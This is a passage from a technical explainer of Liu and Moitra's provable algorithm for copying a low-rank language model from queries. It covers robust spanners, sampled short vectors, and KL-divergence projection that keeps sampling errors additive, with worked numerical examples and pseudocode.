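In the example, n = 4 and γ = 0.001, so the threshold is 0.002. The singular values are about 1.42, 0.81 and 0.0009. The algorithm discards the third direction and keeps two histories, as it did without the error. If it keeps the histories at 0.1 and 0.9, combining them with coefficients 0.625 and 0.375 approximates the history at 0.4 with an error of 0.001.

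Liu and Moitra prove that the selected vectors form a (2, 3γS√(nd))-spanner for the original list, where d is the number of entries in each vector. The discarded part of any vector has length at most γ√n. The error in approximating a vector comes from its own discarded part and those of up to S selected vectors. The selected vectors' parts are each multiplied by at most 2, so the total error has length at most (2S + 1)γ√n, which is at most 3Sγ√n. Converting this length to the L1 norm multiplies the bound by at most √d.

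This bound requires very accurate rows. With S = 10 and a list of 10,000 vectors with 10,000 entries each, it equals 300,000γ, so guaranteeing an L1 error of 0.01 requires the vectors to lie within about 0.00000003 of an S-dimensional space. Actual errors could be much smaller, but the copier's proof has to rely on this worst-case bound. Because d must also be manageable and the full rows have exponentially many entries, the copier works with shortened versions of them.

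### A sample that covers most histories

The swap algorithm also has to search for a history with a large coefficient, which is a problem because there are O^t histories of length t. Networks also have exponentially many paths, but Kleinberg's algorithm doesn't need to list them. It uses a shortest-path program to find the path that maximises a given linear function, and it needs only d² × log₂ d calls to that program, up to a constant factor. *Volumetric Spanners* (2013) reuses this result to choose which options a learner should explore.

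A copier has no such program for histories and can only test one prefix at a time with conditional queries. With such a program, it could solve the password problem from the previous section in one call by finding the history of length n that makes a final 1 most likely.

Liu and Moitra's copier instead draws a random list of histories from the model and looks for a spanner on that list. It can draw each history with an ordinary query, by submitting the empty prefix and keeping the first t tokens of the reply. They prove that a list of polynomial size is enough when the rows lie exactly in an S-dimensional space. With high probability, the list then contains at most S histories whose rows can be combined linearly, with coefficients between −1 and 1, to give the row of a new random history in all but a fraction ε of cases.

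Each set of S histories on the list covers a region made up of all combinations of their rows with coefficients between −1 and 1. The list is long enough that, almost certainly for all regions at once, the fraction of sampled rows inside a region is close to the probability that a random row falls inside it. By the existence proof, one of the sets covers every row on the list, so its region contains a random row with probability at least 1 − ε.

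A symmetry argument gives a rough idea of how many histories are enough. If we draw n + 1 random histories, the S that together have the largest volume cover all the rest. If we then set aside one of the n + 1 at random and it is not among those S, the same S still have the largest volume in the remaining n, and they cover the one set aside. So a spanner chosen from n histories misses a new one with probability at most S/(n + 1), averaged over draws of the list. With S = 10 and n = 9,999, that is at most one in a thousand. Liu and Moitra's proof needs a far longer list, but its guarantee holds with high probability for the particular list that the copier draws.

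The copier also adds to its sampled histories every one-token extension of the spanning prefixes it chose at the previous length. There are at most S × O of these extensions, and a random sample could easily miss those that end in an unlikely token. The copier generates strings by moving from one length to the next, so it needs to express every extension in terms of the new spanning prefixes.

The robust algorithm then selects at most S spanning prefixes from the combined list. They express every history on the list with coefficients of at most 2 in size, but for a new random history the proof only guarantees a limit of 2S. This is because the new history is a combination of up to S ideal spanning histories, with coefficients of at most 1, and each of these is a combination of the selected prefixes, with coefficients of at most 2. Each selected prefix can therefore receive a total coefficient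 of up to 2S, or 20 for S = 10. For all but a share γ of histories, the error is at most 2Sγ in L1 distance, where γ is now an accuracy that the copier sets in advance. The coefficient limit of 2S is weaker than 2 but far smaller than the exponentially large coefficients that an arbitrary basis may need.

The copier can be completely wrong about the histories that are left out. In the password example with 100 bits, a sample of a million histories contains the password with probability less than 10^−23. Without it, all the sampled rows are identical, so the copier keeps a single prefix of length 100 and predicts a final 0 even after the password. This error comes from the sampling, since the robust algorithm would keep the password if it were on the list. The error barely affects the total variation distance, because the source almost never emits the password.

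The copier misses a history only if the history is rare and its row is unusual. Almost every history of 50 tokens is extremely rare, but in the two-state machine all their rows are combinations of the same two rows. Rarity here is measured under the model's own distribution, and people may submit prompts that the model would almost never generate. The theorem does not guarantee that the copy will continue such a prompt correctly, even if the copy and the original are almost indistinguishable on strings that the model generates from the start.

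## Building the description from sampled continuations

The copier picks its spanning prefixes by comparing rows of the continuation matrix, but it can't estimate the entries for long futures by counting replies. With an alphabet of two, there are about 10^15 possible futures of 50 tokens. If they were equally likely, a million replies to the same prefix would almost certainly all be different. Liu and Moitra instead calculate the probability of a long future from the probabilities of single tokens.

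### Turning samples into probabilities

There are only O possible next tokens, so the copier can estimate their probabilities after a prefix by repeating the query and counting the first tokens of the replies. To estimate the probability of a longer future, it multiplies the estimated probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. In the two-state machine, x follows xx with probability 0.701 and follows xxx with probability 0.717, so the future xx has probability 0.701 × 0.717 ≈ 0.503 after the history xx. A future of 50 tokens requires 50 estimates, each for a different prefix.

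The copier estimates the next-token probabilities only once for each prefix, stores them, and reuses them whenever that prefix comes up again. It does this because the later steps need exact probabilities from a single distribution, even if that distribution is slightly wrong. Suppose the copier instead estimated the probabilities after xx twice, getting 0.69 for x the first time and 0.28 for y the second. If it used the first number for the futures that begin with x and the second for those that begin with y, the probabilities of the four futures would add up to 0.97, so they couldn't all come from one distribution.

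To see that this gives a valid probability distribution, imagine a tree with the empty string at its root. Each node is a prefix, and each of its O branches adds one token. Suppose we label the branches at every node with estimated next-token probabilities. The probability of a string is the product of the numbers along its path. The numbers leaving each node add up to one, so the probabilities of all the strings do too. The tree therefore defines a language model, which we can call the simulated model.

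This tree is too large to build in full, since with two tokens and T = 100 it has about 10^30 nodes that need estimates. But the copier can build it lazily, estimating a node only when a calculation first reaches it. A million calculations, each following a path of at most 100 nodes, visit at most 100 million nodes. The answers have exactly the same distribution as answers from a complete tree, because each node's estimate uses its own fresh queries and the timing of those queries doesn't matter. This remains true when the copier uses earlier answers to decide which prefixes to look at next.

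The estimates must be accurate at every node of the imaginary tree, including those the copier never visits, because the proof compares the whole simulated model with the original. The proof therefore allows each node a failure probability of only δ/O^T, where δ is the failure probability for the entire tree. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the reciprocal of the failure probability. With two possible tokens, T = 100 and δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 14 times as many queries per node as it would for a single node with a 1% chance of failure.

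If each next-token distribution is within total variation distance ε/T of the true one, then after any history the distribution of the entire future is within ε. We can see this by generating a future from both models at once, making their tokens agree as often as possible. At each step, the chance that the tokens differ for the first time is at most ε/T, and there are at most T steps, so the two futures differ with probability at most ε. With T = 100, an error of 0.0001 per token gives an error of at most 0.01 for the entire future.

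The simulated probability of an individual future can still be far from the true one. If a token has true probability 0.00001 and the copier estimates it at 0.00004, the error is well within the limit of 0.0001. But for a future with ten such tokens, the simulated probability could be a million times too large. Both models emit that future so rarely that it hardly affects the total variation distance.

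The simulated model usually does not have rank S either, because each node has its own estimation error and these errors generally don't preserve the linear relations between the true rows. The copier has exact probabilities for the simulated model, but that model is only close to a low-rank one, so the copier can't simply run the algorithm that Kakade and colleagues designed for exact probabilities. The robust spanner algorithm from the previous section can handle the rows of such a model.

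### Why every token gets a minimum probability

If a token never appears among the replies at some node, its estimated probability is zero, and so is that of every future that passes through it. These zeros would cause problems later because, when the copier generates strings, it divides by the probability of the token it has just emitted and compares distributions using KL divergence, which a zero can make infinite.

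The copier avoids this by raising any next-token probability below ε/(10O)² to that minimum, where ε is now the accuracy required at each node, and adjusting the others so that the total is still one. With two tokens and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 0.000025. Even if every token needed the full increase, the total probability added would be ε/(100O), or 0.00005 in this case, which is well within the allowed error.

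After this change, a future of 100 tokens has probability at least 0.000025^100, or about 10^−460, and the natural logarithm of that bound is only about −1,060. The logarithms in the KL divergence therefore grow only linearly with the length of the future, even though the probabilities shrink exponentially. This is why a polynomial number of samples is enough for the proof, even though it has to cover extremely unlikely futures.

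### Shortening the rows

The copier can now calculate any entry of a row, but a row has far too many entries to write down. The copier needs a short vector for each history that preserves the linear relations between the rows. It can build these vectors by picking some futures at random and recording only their entries. This works if the copier picks futures that are likely to follow the histories and compensates for picking some more often than others.

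For the histories xx and yy in the two-state machine, the copier draws futures from the average of their two rows and divides each entry in the rows by the average probability of its future.

| Future | After xx | After yy | Average | xx ÷ average | yy ÷ average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.503 | 0.141 | 0.322 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 1.124 |
| xy | 0.198 | 0.158 | 0.178 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0.225 |
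| yx | 0.158 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.225 |
| yy | 0.141 | 0.503 | 0.322 | 0.44 | 1.56 | 1.124 |

The L1 distance between the two rows is 0.804. A future drawn from the average is xx or yy with probability 0.644, in which case the difference is 1.124. Otherwise the difference is 0.225. The expected difference is therefore

0.644 × 1.124 + 0.356 × 0.225 = 0.804,

which is exactly the L1 distance. A single draw gives a poor estimate, but the average over 1,000 draws has a typical error of about 0.014.

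The same calculation works for any linear combination of rows. Let D be the distribution from which the copier draws futures, and give each history h a coefficient c_h. Then

‖Σ_h c_h × (row for h)‖₁ = Σ_f |Σ_h c_h Pr[f | h]| = Σ_f D(f) × |Σ_h c_h Pr[f | h]| / D(f).

The last sum is the expected value, over a future f drawn from D, of the expression that follows D(f). If the copier draws n futures f₁, …, fₙ, it represents the history h by the vector

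v_h = (Pr[f₁ | h] / (n D(f₁)), …, Pr[fₙ | h] / (n D(fₙ))).

The expected L1 norm of any combination of these short vectors then equals the L1 norm of the same combination of full rows.

To keep this exact, the copier draws the futures from the simulated model, whose probabilities it uses in the division. It starts at the node for h, chooses each branch with the probability recorded on it, and estimates any new node it reaches. Sampling a future from the original model would take only one query, but the frequencies of the futures would not quite match the probabilities in the formula.

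The expected value would be right for any D that gives every relevant future a positive probability, including the uniform distribution, but a poor choice of D can require an enormous number of draws. Suppose history g is always followed by the future f, while history h is followed by f only once in a million times. If the copier draws 1,000 futures from h's distribution alone, it misses f 99.9% of the time, and every entry of g's short vector is zero. If it does draw f, it divides by one in a million, which puts a huge entry in g's vector. Neither outcome gives a useful estimate, even though their average is correct.

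Drawing from the average of the two distributions solves this. The future f now comes up about half the time, and no entry can exceed 2 before the division by n. In general, if D is the average of m conditional distributions, D(f) is at least 1/m times the probability of f after any one history, so the ratio of that probability to D(f) is at most m.

This bound is what makes random sampling reliable. With two histories and coefficients between −1 and 1, each draw contributes a number between 0 and 2 to the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average over 4,000 draws is off by more than 0.1 is at most

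2 × exp(−2 × 4,000 × 0.1² / 2²) = 2 × exp(−20) ≈ 0.000000004.

It makes no difference whether there are four possible futures or 10^15.

The copier doesn't know in advance which combinations it will need, so the short vectors have to work for all of them at once. There are infinitely many, but a small change in the coefficients makes only a small change in the norm. It is therefore enough for the estimates to be accurate on a fine grid of coefficients. The size of the grid is exponential in the number of non-zero coefficients, but the required number of draws grows only with the logarithm of that size. Liu and Moitra's proof draws k futures from each of the m conditional distributions, for mk futures in all, and shows that it is enough to take

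k ≥ 100 × m × r⁴ × log⁴(m/(τδγ)) / γ².

Here γ is the error allowed in the norm, δ is the probability of failure, and r limits both the size of the coefficients and how many can be non-zero. τ appears because the same vectors also approximately preserve a version of KL divergence between combinations of rows. The proof keeps the logarithms in this divergence finite by raising any smaller value to a tiny floor, which can be as low as τ.

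A spanner for the short vectors is now also an approximate spanner for the full rows. Its error on a history z is the norm of the difference between z's vector and a combination of the chosen vectors. This difference is a linear combination of vectors, so if its norm is small for the short vectors, it is also small for the full rows. The copier can therefore do the whole search among vectors of manageable length.

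### How estimation errors affect the short vectors

The robust spanner algorithm also needs the short vectors to lie very close to an S-dimensional space. With the true probabilities they would lie exactly in one, because dropping some columns of a matrix and rescaling the rest can't raise its rank. The simulated probabilities differ slightly, and dividing them by a small D(f) could make the error large.

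Some futures do have large relative errors, such as the one whose simulated probability was a million times too large, but the copier rarely draws them. Suppose the true and simulated probabilities differ by at most ε in total over all futures. Then the futures where they differ by more than √ε times the future's probability have a total probability of at most √ε. With ε = 10^−16, the copier has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of drawing such a future, and the relative error for every other future is at most 10^−8.

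The next-token estimates must therefore be far more accurate than the spanner that the copier builds from them. The spanner must in turn be far more accurate than the finished copy, because the copier reuses the spanner for every token it generates.

Kakade and colleagues had also divided by an average over chosen histories, to stop unlikely futures from vanishing in their overlap matrices. But they estimated the probabilities in each ratio from samples of the original model. They needed estimates with a small percentage error, which are difficult to get when even one token in the future is very unlikely. They therefore added a test to detect and leave out such futures, and proved that these futures contribute little to the total. Liu and Moitra don't need this test because their copier calculates every ratio exactly within the simulated model.

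Sampled futures work here because rare futures contribute little to the L1 norm of a combination with small coefficients. This is no longer true when the linear relations are between logits instead of probabilities. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* shows this with a two-outcome source whose probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits.

Suppose a source has two possible outcomes, with logits 40 and 0 in one version and 40 and 20 in another. The second outcome has probability of about 4 × 10^−18 in one version and 2 × 10^−9 in the other, so a million samples from either will almost certainly contain only the first outcome. But if a learner divides the logits by 40, the probability of the first outcome becomes 0.73 in one version and 0.62 in the other. This difference depends entirely on the logit of an outcome that the samples almost certainly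 did not contain. The paper's algorithm therefore queries logits directly. It adds a future to its list only when a check on sampled strings finds a mismatch.

### Choosing spanning prefixes for each length

The copier works through the history lengths in order, starting with the empty string, the only history of length zero. For each new length, it uses the pool from the previous section, which combines random histories with every one-token extension of the previous length's spanning prefixes. It computes short vectors for the pool and runs the robust spanner algorithm on them.

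A small example shows why random histories alone may not be enough. A source almost always starts with r. It starts with p one time in a million, and with q equally rarely. The second token is always z. After that, the source emits only x's if it started with p and only y's if it started with q. If it started with r, it emits either all x's or all y's, with equal probability.

At length one, the row for r is half the row for p plus half the row for q, so p and q can serve as the spanning prefixes. At length two, a sample of 10,000 random histories has a 2% chance of containing pz or qz. If it contains neither, all the sampled rows are identical and the copier keeps only rz. It then can't express the row for either pz or qz, but it needs both to describe the strings that start with r, which are almost all of them.

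If the copier replaces pz and qz separately with multiples of rz, every multiple from 0 to 2 approximates either row equally badly in L1 distance. The copier could then choose zero for both and have no prediction for the most common strings. Including pz and qz in the pool prevents this, because the new spanning prefixes must express both rows with coefficients of at most 2.

Liu and Moitra's copier rewrites the whole combination in one step, so it would not fail in this example. But their proof still needs the extensions in the pool. An approximate combination of rows may give some futures slightly negative values, and the sampling procedure requires a positive value for every stored future. The proof shows that, after a small adjustment to the coefficients, the futures that still violate this requirement are rare continuations of the spanning prefixes. Each extension is close to a small-coefficient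 combination of the new spanning prefixes, so these futures must also be rare after the extensions. The copier draws its stored futures from continuations of both the spanning prefixes and the extensions, so it is unlikely to draw one of these futures.

### What the copier stores

After choosing the spanning prefixes for a length, the copier discards the rest of the pool. It then computes and keeps new short vectors for the spanning prefixes and the extensions. With S = 10 and two tokens, the average now runs over at most 30 distributions instead of thousands, so the copier needs fewer futures.

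The whole learning procedure looks like this:

```
PROBABILITY(future f after prefix h):
    for each prefix g on the path from h towards hf:
        if g has no stored estimate:
            query g many times and count the next tokens
            raise tiny frequencies to the minimum; make the sum 1
            store the result for g
    return the product of the stored probabilities along the path

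SHORT-VECTORS(prefixes h1, ..., hm):
    draw k futures from the simulated model after each prefix
    for each drawn future f:
        weight(f) = 1 / (k × sum over i of PROBABILITY(f after hi))
        entry f of the vector for hi = weight(f) × PROBABILITY(f after hi)
    return the vectors, the drawn futures and the weights

LEARN:
    spanning[0] = {empty string}
    for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
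        store the next-token probabilities of every prefix in spanning[t]
        if t = T − 1: stop
        extensions = every prefix in spanning[t] followed by every token
        pool = extensions and many random histories of length t + 1
        spanning[t+1] = ROBUST-SPANNER(SHORT-VECTORS(pool))
        store SHORT-VECTORS(spanning[t+1] and extensions)
```

The weight in the pseudocode equals 1/(n D(f)) in the formula above, since n = mk and D(f) is the sum of the m probabilities divided by m.

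The finished description contains, for each length:

- at most S spanning prefixes;
- a table of their next-token probabilities, with one row per prefix and one column per token;
- a short vector for each spanning prefix, and for each one-token extension of the spanning prefixes of the previous length;
- the futures behind the entries of those vectors, and the weight of each future.

The sampling procedure sets a minimum for the probability of each future. The short vectors contain rescaled probabilities, so the copier keeps the weights to rescale the minimum in the same way. The procedure uses the text of the prefixes and futures only as labels for the rows and columns. To generate new strings, it needs only the next-token tables, the short vectors and the weights.

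The description doesn't include the transitions from one length to the next, which would express each extension in terms of the new spanning prefixes. Storing them would take much less space than storing the short vectors. Kakade and colleagues describe a rank-S model exactly with one matrix for each token and position, each with at most S rows and S columns, a structural result they trace to work by Jaeger in 2000. For S = 10, two tokens and T = 100, that is at most 200 matrices, or 20,000 numbers. The short vectors would take up to about 90 million numbers even if the copier drew only 1,000 futures from each distribution, and the proof requires many more.

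The extra space lets the copier choose the coefficients at each step. Repeatedly multiplying by stored matrices can make the coefficients grow exponentially. With the short vectors, the copier can instead compute each transition as it generates a string, using the combination that describes the string so far and limiting the size of the new coefficients.

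## Sampling from the copy without compounding errors

To generate a string, the copier needs the next-token probabilities after everything it has generated so far, but it has stored them only for the spanning prefixes. For any other string, it keeps at most S coefficients that express the string's row as a combination of the spanning prefixes' rows, and it updates them after every token.

### The update with exact rows

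Let x be the string so far, with length t, and let α_h be its coefficient on the spanning prefix h:

row for x = Σ_h α_h × (row for h).

Next-token probabilities are sums of entries in a row, so the same coefficients apply to them:

Pr[o | x] = Σ_h α_h × Pr[o | h].

The copier draws a token o with these probabilities. The row for xo is a piece of the row for x, rescaled to sum to one, and the same holds for each h. Therefore

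row for xo = Σ_h α_h × (Pr[o | h] / Pr[o | x]) × (row for ho).

This is the renormalisation step. It favours the spanning prefixes that made o likely. The right-hand side now contains extensions ho, which have length t + 1 but are usually not spanning prefixes of that length. The copier therefore needs a change of basis. If β_{ho,g} are coefficients that express the row for ho in terms of the new spanning prefixes g, substituting them in gives the new list:

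α′_g = Σ_h α_h × (Pr[o | h] / Pr[o | x]) × β_{ho,g}.

In the two-state machine, suppose the spanning prefixes are xx and yy at length two, and xxx and yyy at length three. The copier has generated xy, which has coefficients 0.40 on xx and 0.60 on yy. The next token is x with probability 0.40 × 0.701 + 0.60 × 0.299 ≈ 0.460. If the copier draws x, it renormalises the coefficients to 0.40 × 0.701/0.460 ≈ 0.61 on xxx and 0.39 on yyx. The prefix xxx is already in the spanning set, and the row for yyx is 0.435 times the row for xxx plus 0.565 times the row for yyy. The coefficients for xyx are therefore 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.435 ≈ 0.78 on xxx and 0.22 on yyy. These give a further x a probability of 0.621, exactly as in the machine.

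### How fixed transitions let errors grow

Liu and Moitra first consider and reject the obvious implementation, which computes the coefficients β once, during learning, and stores them, so that each update is a multiplication by a fixed matrix. With this approach, both the coefficients and the error can grow exponentially with the length of the string.

Suppose that at each length the copier has two spanning prefixes whose rows are one billionth apart in L1 distance, which the robust spanner algorithm can keep if its threshold is low enough. Suppose also that the rows of their extensions are within a billionth of the rows of the next two spanning prefixes. The copier might then store the first extension as 2 times the first new prefix minus the second, and the second extension as 2 times the second new prefix minus the first. The spanner's guarantee permits both choices because no coefficient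 is above 2 and each error is at most two billionths.

A string that starts with coefficients (1, 0) next has (2, −1), then (5, −4), (14, −13) and (41, −40). The coefficients roughly triple with each token, as long as the renormalising factors stay close to 1. After 18 tokens they are about 194 million, so a difference of one billionth can become an error of up to 0.19. After 20 tokens the error can be 1.7, close to the maximum L1 distance of 2.

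The general worst case is worse. If no current coefficient exceeds K and no stored one exceeds 2, the new ones can be as large as 2SK even before renormalising. With S = 10, the coefficients can therefore grow by a factor of 20 per token. Kakade and colleagues could prevent such growth only for models with high fidelity.

The large coefficients in the example are unnecessary. The two rows are so similar that (1, 0) describes the same row as (41, −40) to within 40 billionths. A copier could therefore replace large coefficients with small ones after each token to keep the coefficients from growing. Choosing the replacement is difficult because the copier's current combination already contains some error.

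### Projecting in L1 distance

Let w be the copier's combination of extensions after renormalising. Let K be the set of all rows that the copier can make from the new spanning prefixes with small coefficients. This set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Let z be the true row for the string so far. The spanner guarantees that z is within a small error of K for nearly all strings. The copier has access to w and K but not z, so it has to use w to pick a member of K.

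The natural choice is the member of K with the smallest L1 distance from w. Call it z′. Because z is also in K, z′ is at least as close to w as z is, and the triangle inequality gives

‖z′ − z‖₁ ≤ ‖z′ − w‖₁ + ‖w − z‖₁ ≤ 2‖w − z‖₁.

The projection may therefore double the error, and a small example shows that it can. Let w give each of four possible futures a probability of 0.25, and let K be the line segment from (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) to the true row z = (0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15). Moving along the segment towards z brings the first two entries closer to 0.25 and moves the last two away from it by the same amount. Every point on the segment is therefore 0.2 from w, so the projection may return the first endpoint, which is 0.4 from z, twice as far as w is.

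A better tie-breaking rule would not help. If the far end is instead (0.349, 0.151, 0.25, 0.25), it is the unique closest point to w on the segment, at distance 0.198. The projection must then return it, and it is 0.398 from z.

A single doubling would do little harm, but the copier projects after every token, so the error could double each time. Fifty doublings multiply an error by about 10^15. To end with an error of 0.01, the copier would have to start with one of about 10^−17, which would take around 10^34 queries, and each additional token would quadruple that number. Nobody has shown that the error in a real copying run would double at every step, but a proof that relies on the triangle inequality can't rule this out, so it can't give a polynomial bound.

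### Projecting in KL divergence

Liu and Moitra solve this by choosing the member of K closest to w in KL divergence. The idea of treating this minimisation as a projection goes back to Csiszar's *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975), which studied when such a projection onto a convex set of distributions exists and what characterises it. The copier needs the following fact.

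Let K be a convex set of probability distributions, let w be any distribution, and let z* be the member of K that minimises KL(z*‖w). Then for every z in K,

KL(z‖z*) ≤ KL(z‖w).

Projecting onto K never moves the copier's estimate further from any member of K, so the copier doesn't need to know which member is the true row.

The proof uses only the fact that z* is a minimum. Assume that all the probabilities involved are positive. For any z in K, the whole segment from z* to z lies in K, so KL divergence from w can't decrease as a point starts to move from z* towards z. Its rate of change at z* is therefore at least zero:

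Σ_j (z_j − z*_j) × (log(z*_j / w_j) + 1) ≥ 0.

The entries of z and z* both sum to one, so the "+ 1" contributes nothing. Moving the terms with z*_j to the other side gives

Σ_j z_j log(z*_j / w_j) ≥ Σ_j z*_j log(z*_j / w_j).

The right-hand side is KL(z*‖w). The left-hand side is KL(z‖w) − KL(z‖z*), since the terms z_j log z_j cancel. Hence

KL(z‖w) ≥ KL(z‖z*) + KL(z*‖w).

KL divergence between distributions is never negative, so dropping the last term gives the result. The stronger inequality that keeps this term is called the Pythagorean inequality, and *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) states it.

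In the four-future example, the KL projection of w is the midpoint of the segment, (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20). The table compares this projection with the far end of the segment and with w.

| Point | L1 distance from w | KL(point‖w) | L1 distance from z | KL(z‖point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0411 |
| far end of the segment | 0.2 | 0.0411 | 0.4 | 0.0847 |
| KL projection | 0.2 | 0.0201 | 0.2 | 0.0210 |
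| true row z | 0.2 | 0.0411 | 0 | 0 |

The projection reduces the divergence from z from 0.0411 to 0.0210. This drop of 0.0201 equals the divergence between the projection and w, so the Pythagorean inequality holds with equality here. The L1 distance from z stays at 0.2. The theorem limits the error in KL divergence, and the proof converts this into total variation distance only at the end.

The name of the inequality comes from ordinary geometry. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022) points out the parallel with projecting a point onto a convex body, where squared Euclidean distance takes the place of KL divergence. This raises the question of why the copier doesn't simply use Euclidean distance, which can't increase under projection either. The trouble is that rows have exponentially many entries. A bound on Euclidean distance gives a bound on L1 distance only after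 multiplying by the square root of the number of futures, which is about 34 million for 50 tokens from an alphabet of two. The corresponding bound for KL divergence, known as Pinsker's inequality, contains no such factor:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q) / 2).

For z and the midpoint it gives a limit of 0.102, and the actual value is 0.1.

Rényi divergences are a family of measures closely related to KL divergence, which is the member whose parameter equals 1. According to *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), the ordinary Pythagorean inequality fails for the other members, though a version of it holds for sets that satisfy a different convexity condition.

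The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. The copier varies the first argument and keeps w as the second. Its set K contains ordinary weighted averages of its members, as the inequality for this projection requires. *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* also covers the reverse projection, which varies the second argument, but the inequality for that projection requires another kind of convexity.

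### The convex programme

The copier does this projection on the stored short vectors, which approximately preserve KL divergence between combinations of rows. Liu and Moitra's sampling procedure (Algorithm 6) works as follows.

```
SAMPLE:
    coefficients = 1 on the empty string
    for t = 0, 1, ..., T − 1:
        p = coefficients × the next-token table for spanning[t]
        raise any entry of p below the minimum; rescale to sum to 1
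        draw a token o with probabilities p and append it
        if t = T − 1: stop
        for each h in spanning[t]:
            n[h] = coefficients[h] × Pr[o | h] / p[o]
        target = sum over h of n[h] × (short vector of ho)
        find a number a[g] for each g in spanning[t+1] such that,
        with combination = sum over g of a[g] × (short vector of g),
            (1) every a[g] is between −3S and 3S
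            (2) every entry of combination is at least its minimum
            (3) the entries of combination add up to 1
            and truncated KL(combination ‖ target) is as small as possible
        coefficients = a
    return the string
```

Here, w is the target and K is the set of combinations that satisfy the three constraints.

The first constraint keeps the coefficients small. The errors in the short vectors scale with the coefficients, so large coefficients would make the vectors an unreliable substitute for the full rows. The learning stage guarantees that coefficients of at most 2S can represent nearly every history. The limit is 3S because the copier may have to rescale those coefficients slightly to satisfy the third constraint. With S = 2, as in the example of the tripling coefficients, no coefficient can exceed 6, whatever the copier generated before.

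The second constraint keeps every entry positive, so the logarithms are defined. The third makes the combination a probability distribution over the stored futures, which the projection inequality requires. Together they ensure that the full row behind the combination is close to a valid distribution, with absolute values that sum to between 1 − η and 1 + η.

All three constraints are linear in the numbers a[g], and the quantity to minimise is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Standard methods solve such problems efficiently, and this one has at most S unknowns, however long the string is. It always has a solution, because the short vector of any spanning prefix satisfies the constraints after a slight rescaling.

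If the target is already an allowed combination, the minimum divergence is zero and the procedure leaves the row unchanged. With exact information, the procedure would therefore generate strings as the ideal update does. The projection changes the row only when errors have pushed the target out of the allowed set.

### Handling negative entries

The target can contain negative entries, even though probabilities cannot be negative. This can happen because some coefficients are negative, and the programme for the previous length kept the combination positive only on that length's stored futures, while the next length has its own list. Ordinary KL divergence uses the logarithm of every entry of the target, so one negative entry would make it undefined.

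Liu and Moitra therefore use a truncated version. For a minimum m > 0, they replace each term x log(x/y) in the sum with

x log max(x, m) − x log max(y, m).

Suppose the minimum is 0.001 and an entry is 0.02 in the combination and −0.01 in the target. The procedure treats the negative entry as 0.001, so the term is 0.02 × log(0.02/0.001) ≈ 0.06. Only the target needs this treatment, because the second constraint keeps the combination's entries above the minimum. The problem stays convex because the target is fixed while the copier searches for the coefficients.

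Raising entries of the target usually makes their sum, C, differ from one. Dividing every entry by C gives a proper distribution and changes each divergence by exactly log C, so the projection inequality still holds with an extra term of at most log C. For instance, if the entries sum to 1.001 after raising, the extra term is about 0.001.

The minimum in the proof is extremely small. Here η stands for the accuracy that the proof assumes for the stored data, which is much finer than the accuracy that the theorem promises for the finished copy. Liu and Moitra set c = η^(10OTS) and use c^(T−t) as the minimum probability of a future when the copier moves from length t to t + 1, multiplied by the future's weight to match the short vectors. (The listing of their algorithm prints the exponent with a minus sign, which would make c larger than 1. Their assumptions give the positive exponent, and the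 proof works only with that.)

The minimum rises by a factor of 1/c with each token because the copier divides by the probability of the token it has just drawn. The copier also rounds its next-token probabilities so that none falls below c^0.1. Dividing by one of them therefore raises an old minimum by at most a factor of c^(−0.1), which leaves it safely below the new one.

With O = 2, T = 100, S = 10 and η = 10^−50, c is 10^−1,000,000. Such a small c is harmless because only its logarithm enters the divergence. No truncated divergence in the proof can exceed 2T log(1/c) in size, which is about 460 million for these numbers. This bound grows polynomially with O, T and S, and it limits how much a very unlikely history can add to an average. An ordinary divergence could be infinite, and a single infinite term would make the average infinite.

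### Why the errors add instead of multiplying

The proof follows one number through the generation of a string. For each length t, let E_t be the average, over histories drawn from the simulated model, of the truncated KL divergence between the true row and the copy's combination for the same history. The average leaves out the rare histories that small coefficients can't represent. (The "true row" here is the simulated model's row. The simulated model is itself very close to the original, so this adds little to the final error.)

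At the start there is nothing to get wrong. The empty string is its own spanning prefix, its coefficient is exactly 1, and E₀ = 0. The main lemma of the analysis is that each token adds at most a fixed amount:

E_{t+1} ≤ E_t + 3η^0.5.

Two things happen to the error between one length and the next. First, the copier appends a token and renormalises. KL divergence behaves well here because it splits exactly into a part for the next token and a part for everything after it:

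KL(P‖Q) = KL(next token under P ‖ next token under Q) + Σ_o P(o) × KL(P after o ‖ Q after o).

Neither part can be negative, so the average divergence that remains after the token is at most the divergence before it, though the divergence can rise after a particular token. For example, if the four futures are xx, xy, yx and yy, the true row z = (0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15) and the midpoint (0.30, 0.20, 0.30, 0.20) both give the next token an even chance of being x, so the divergence in the next token is zero. After an x, the true probabilities for the final token are 0.5 and 0.5 and the copy's are 0.6 and 0.4, so the divergence is 0.0204. After a y, the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the copy's are still 0.6 and 0.4, so the divergence rises to 0.0216. The average is 0.0210, the same as before the token.

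Second, the copier changes basis by solving the convex programme. By the projection inequality, this doesn't increase the divergence from the true row, apart from small additions. The approximations in the short vectors and the spanner add at most η^0.5 per token if η is small enough.

The term log C is harder to bound, because C can be much larger than 1 when some of the target's entries are negative. The entries add up to about 1, but raising the negative ones to the minimum leaves nothing to offset the positive ones. Suppose the copy's row has entries 3δ and −2δ, for a tiny δ, for the two futures that start with o. The copy's probability for o is then δ, dividing by it gives 3 and −2, and C is about 3. This can happen only for tokens that the copy makes very unlikely, because the absolute values in its whole row add up to at most 1 + η, which keeps the negative entries small. If such a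 token is truly rare, it hardly affects the average. If it isn't, the copy's probability for it is far too low, and the next-token part of the splitting formula is large. That part drops out of the divergence once the copier has drawn the token, which makes up for log C. Averaged over all tokens, the net addition is at most log(1 + (O + 2)η).

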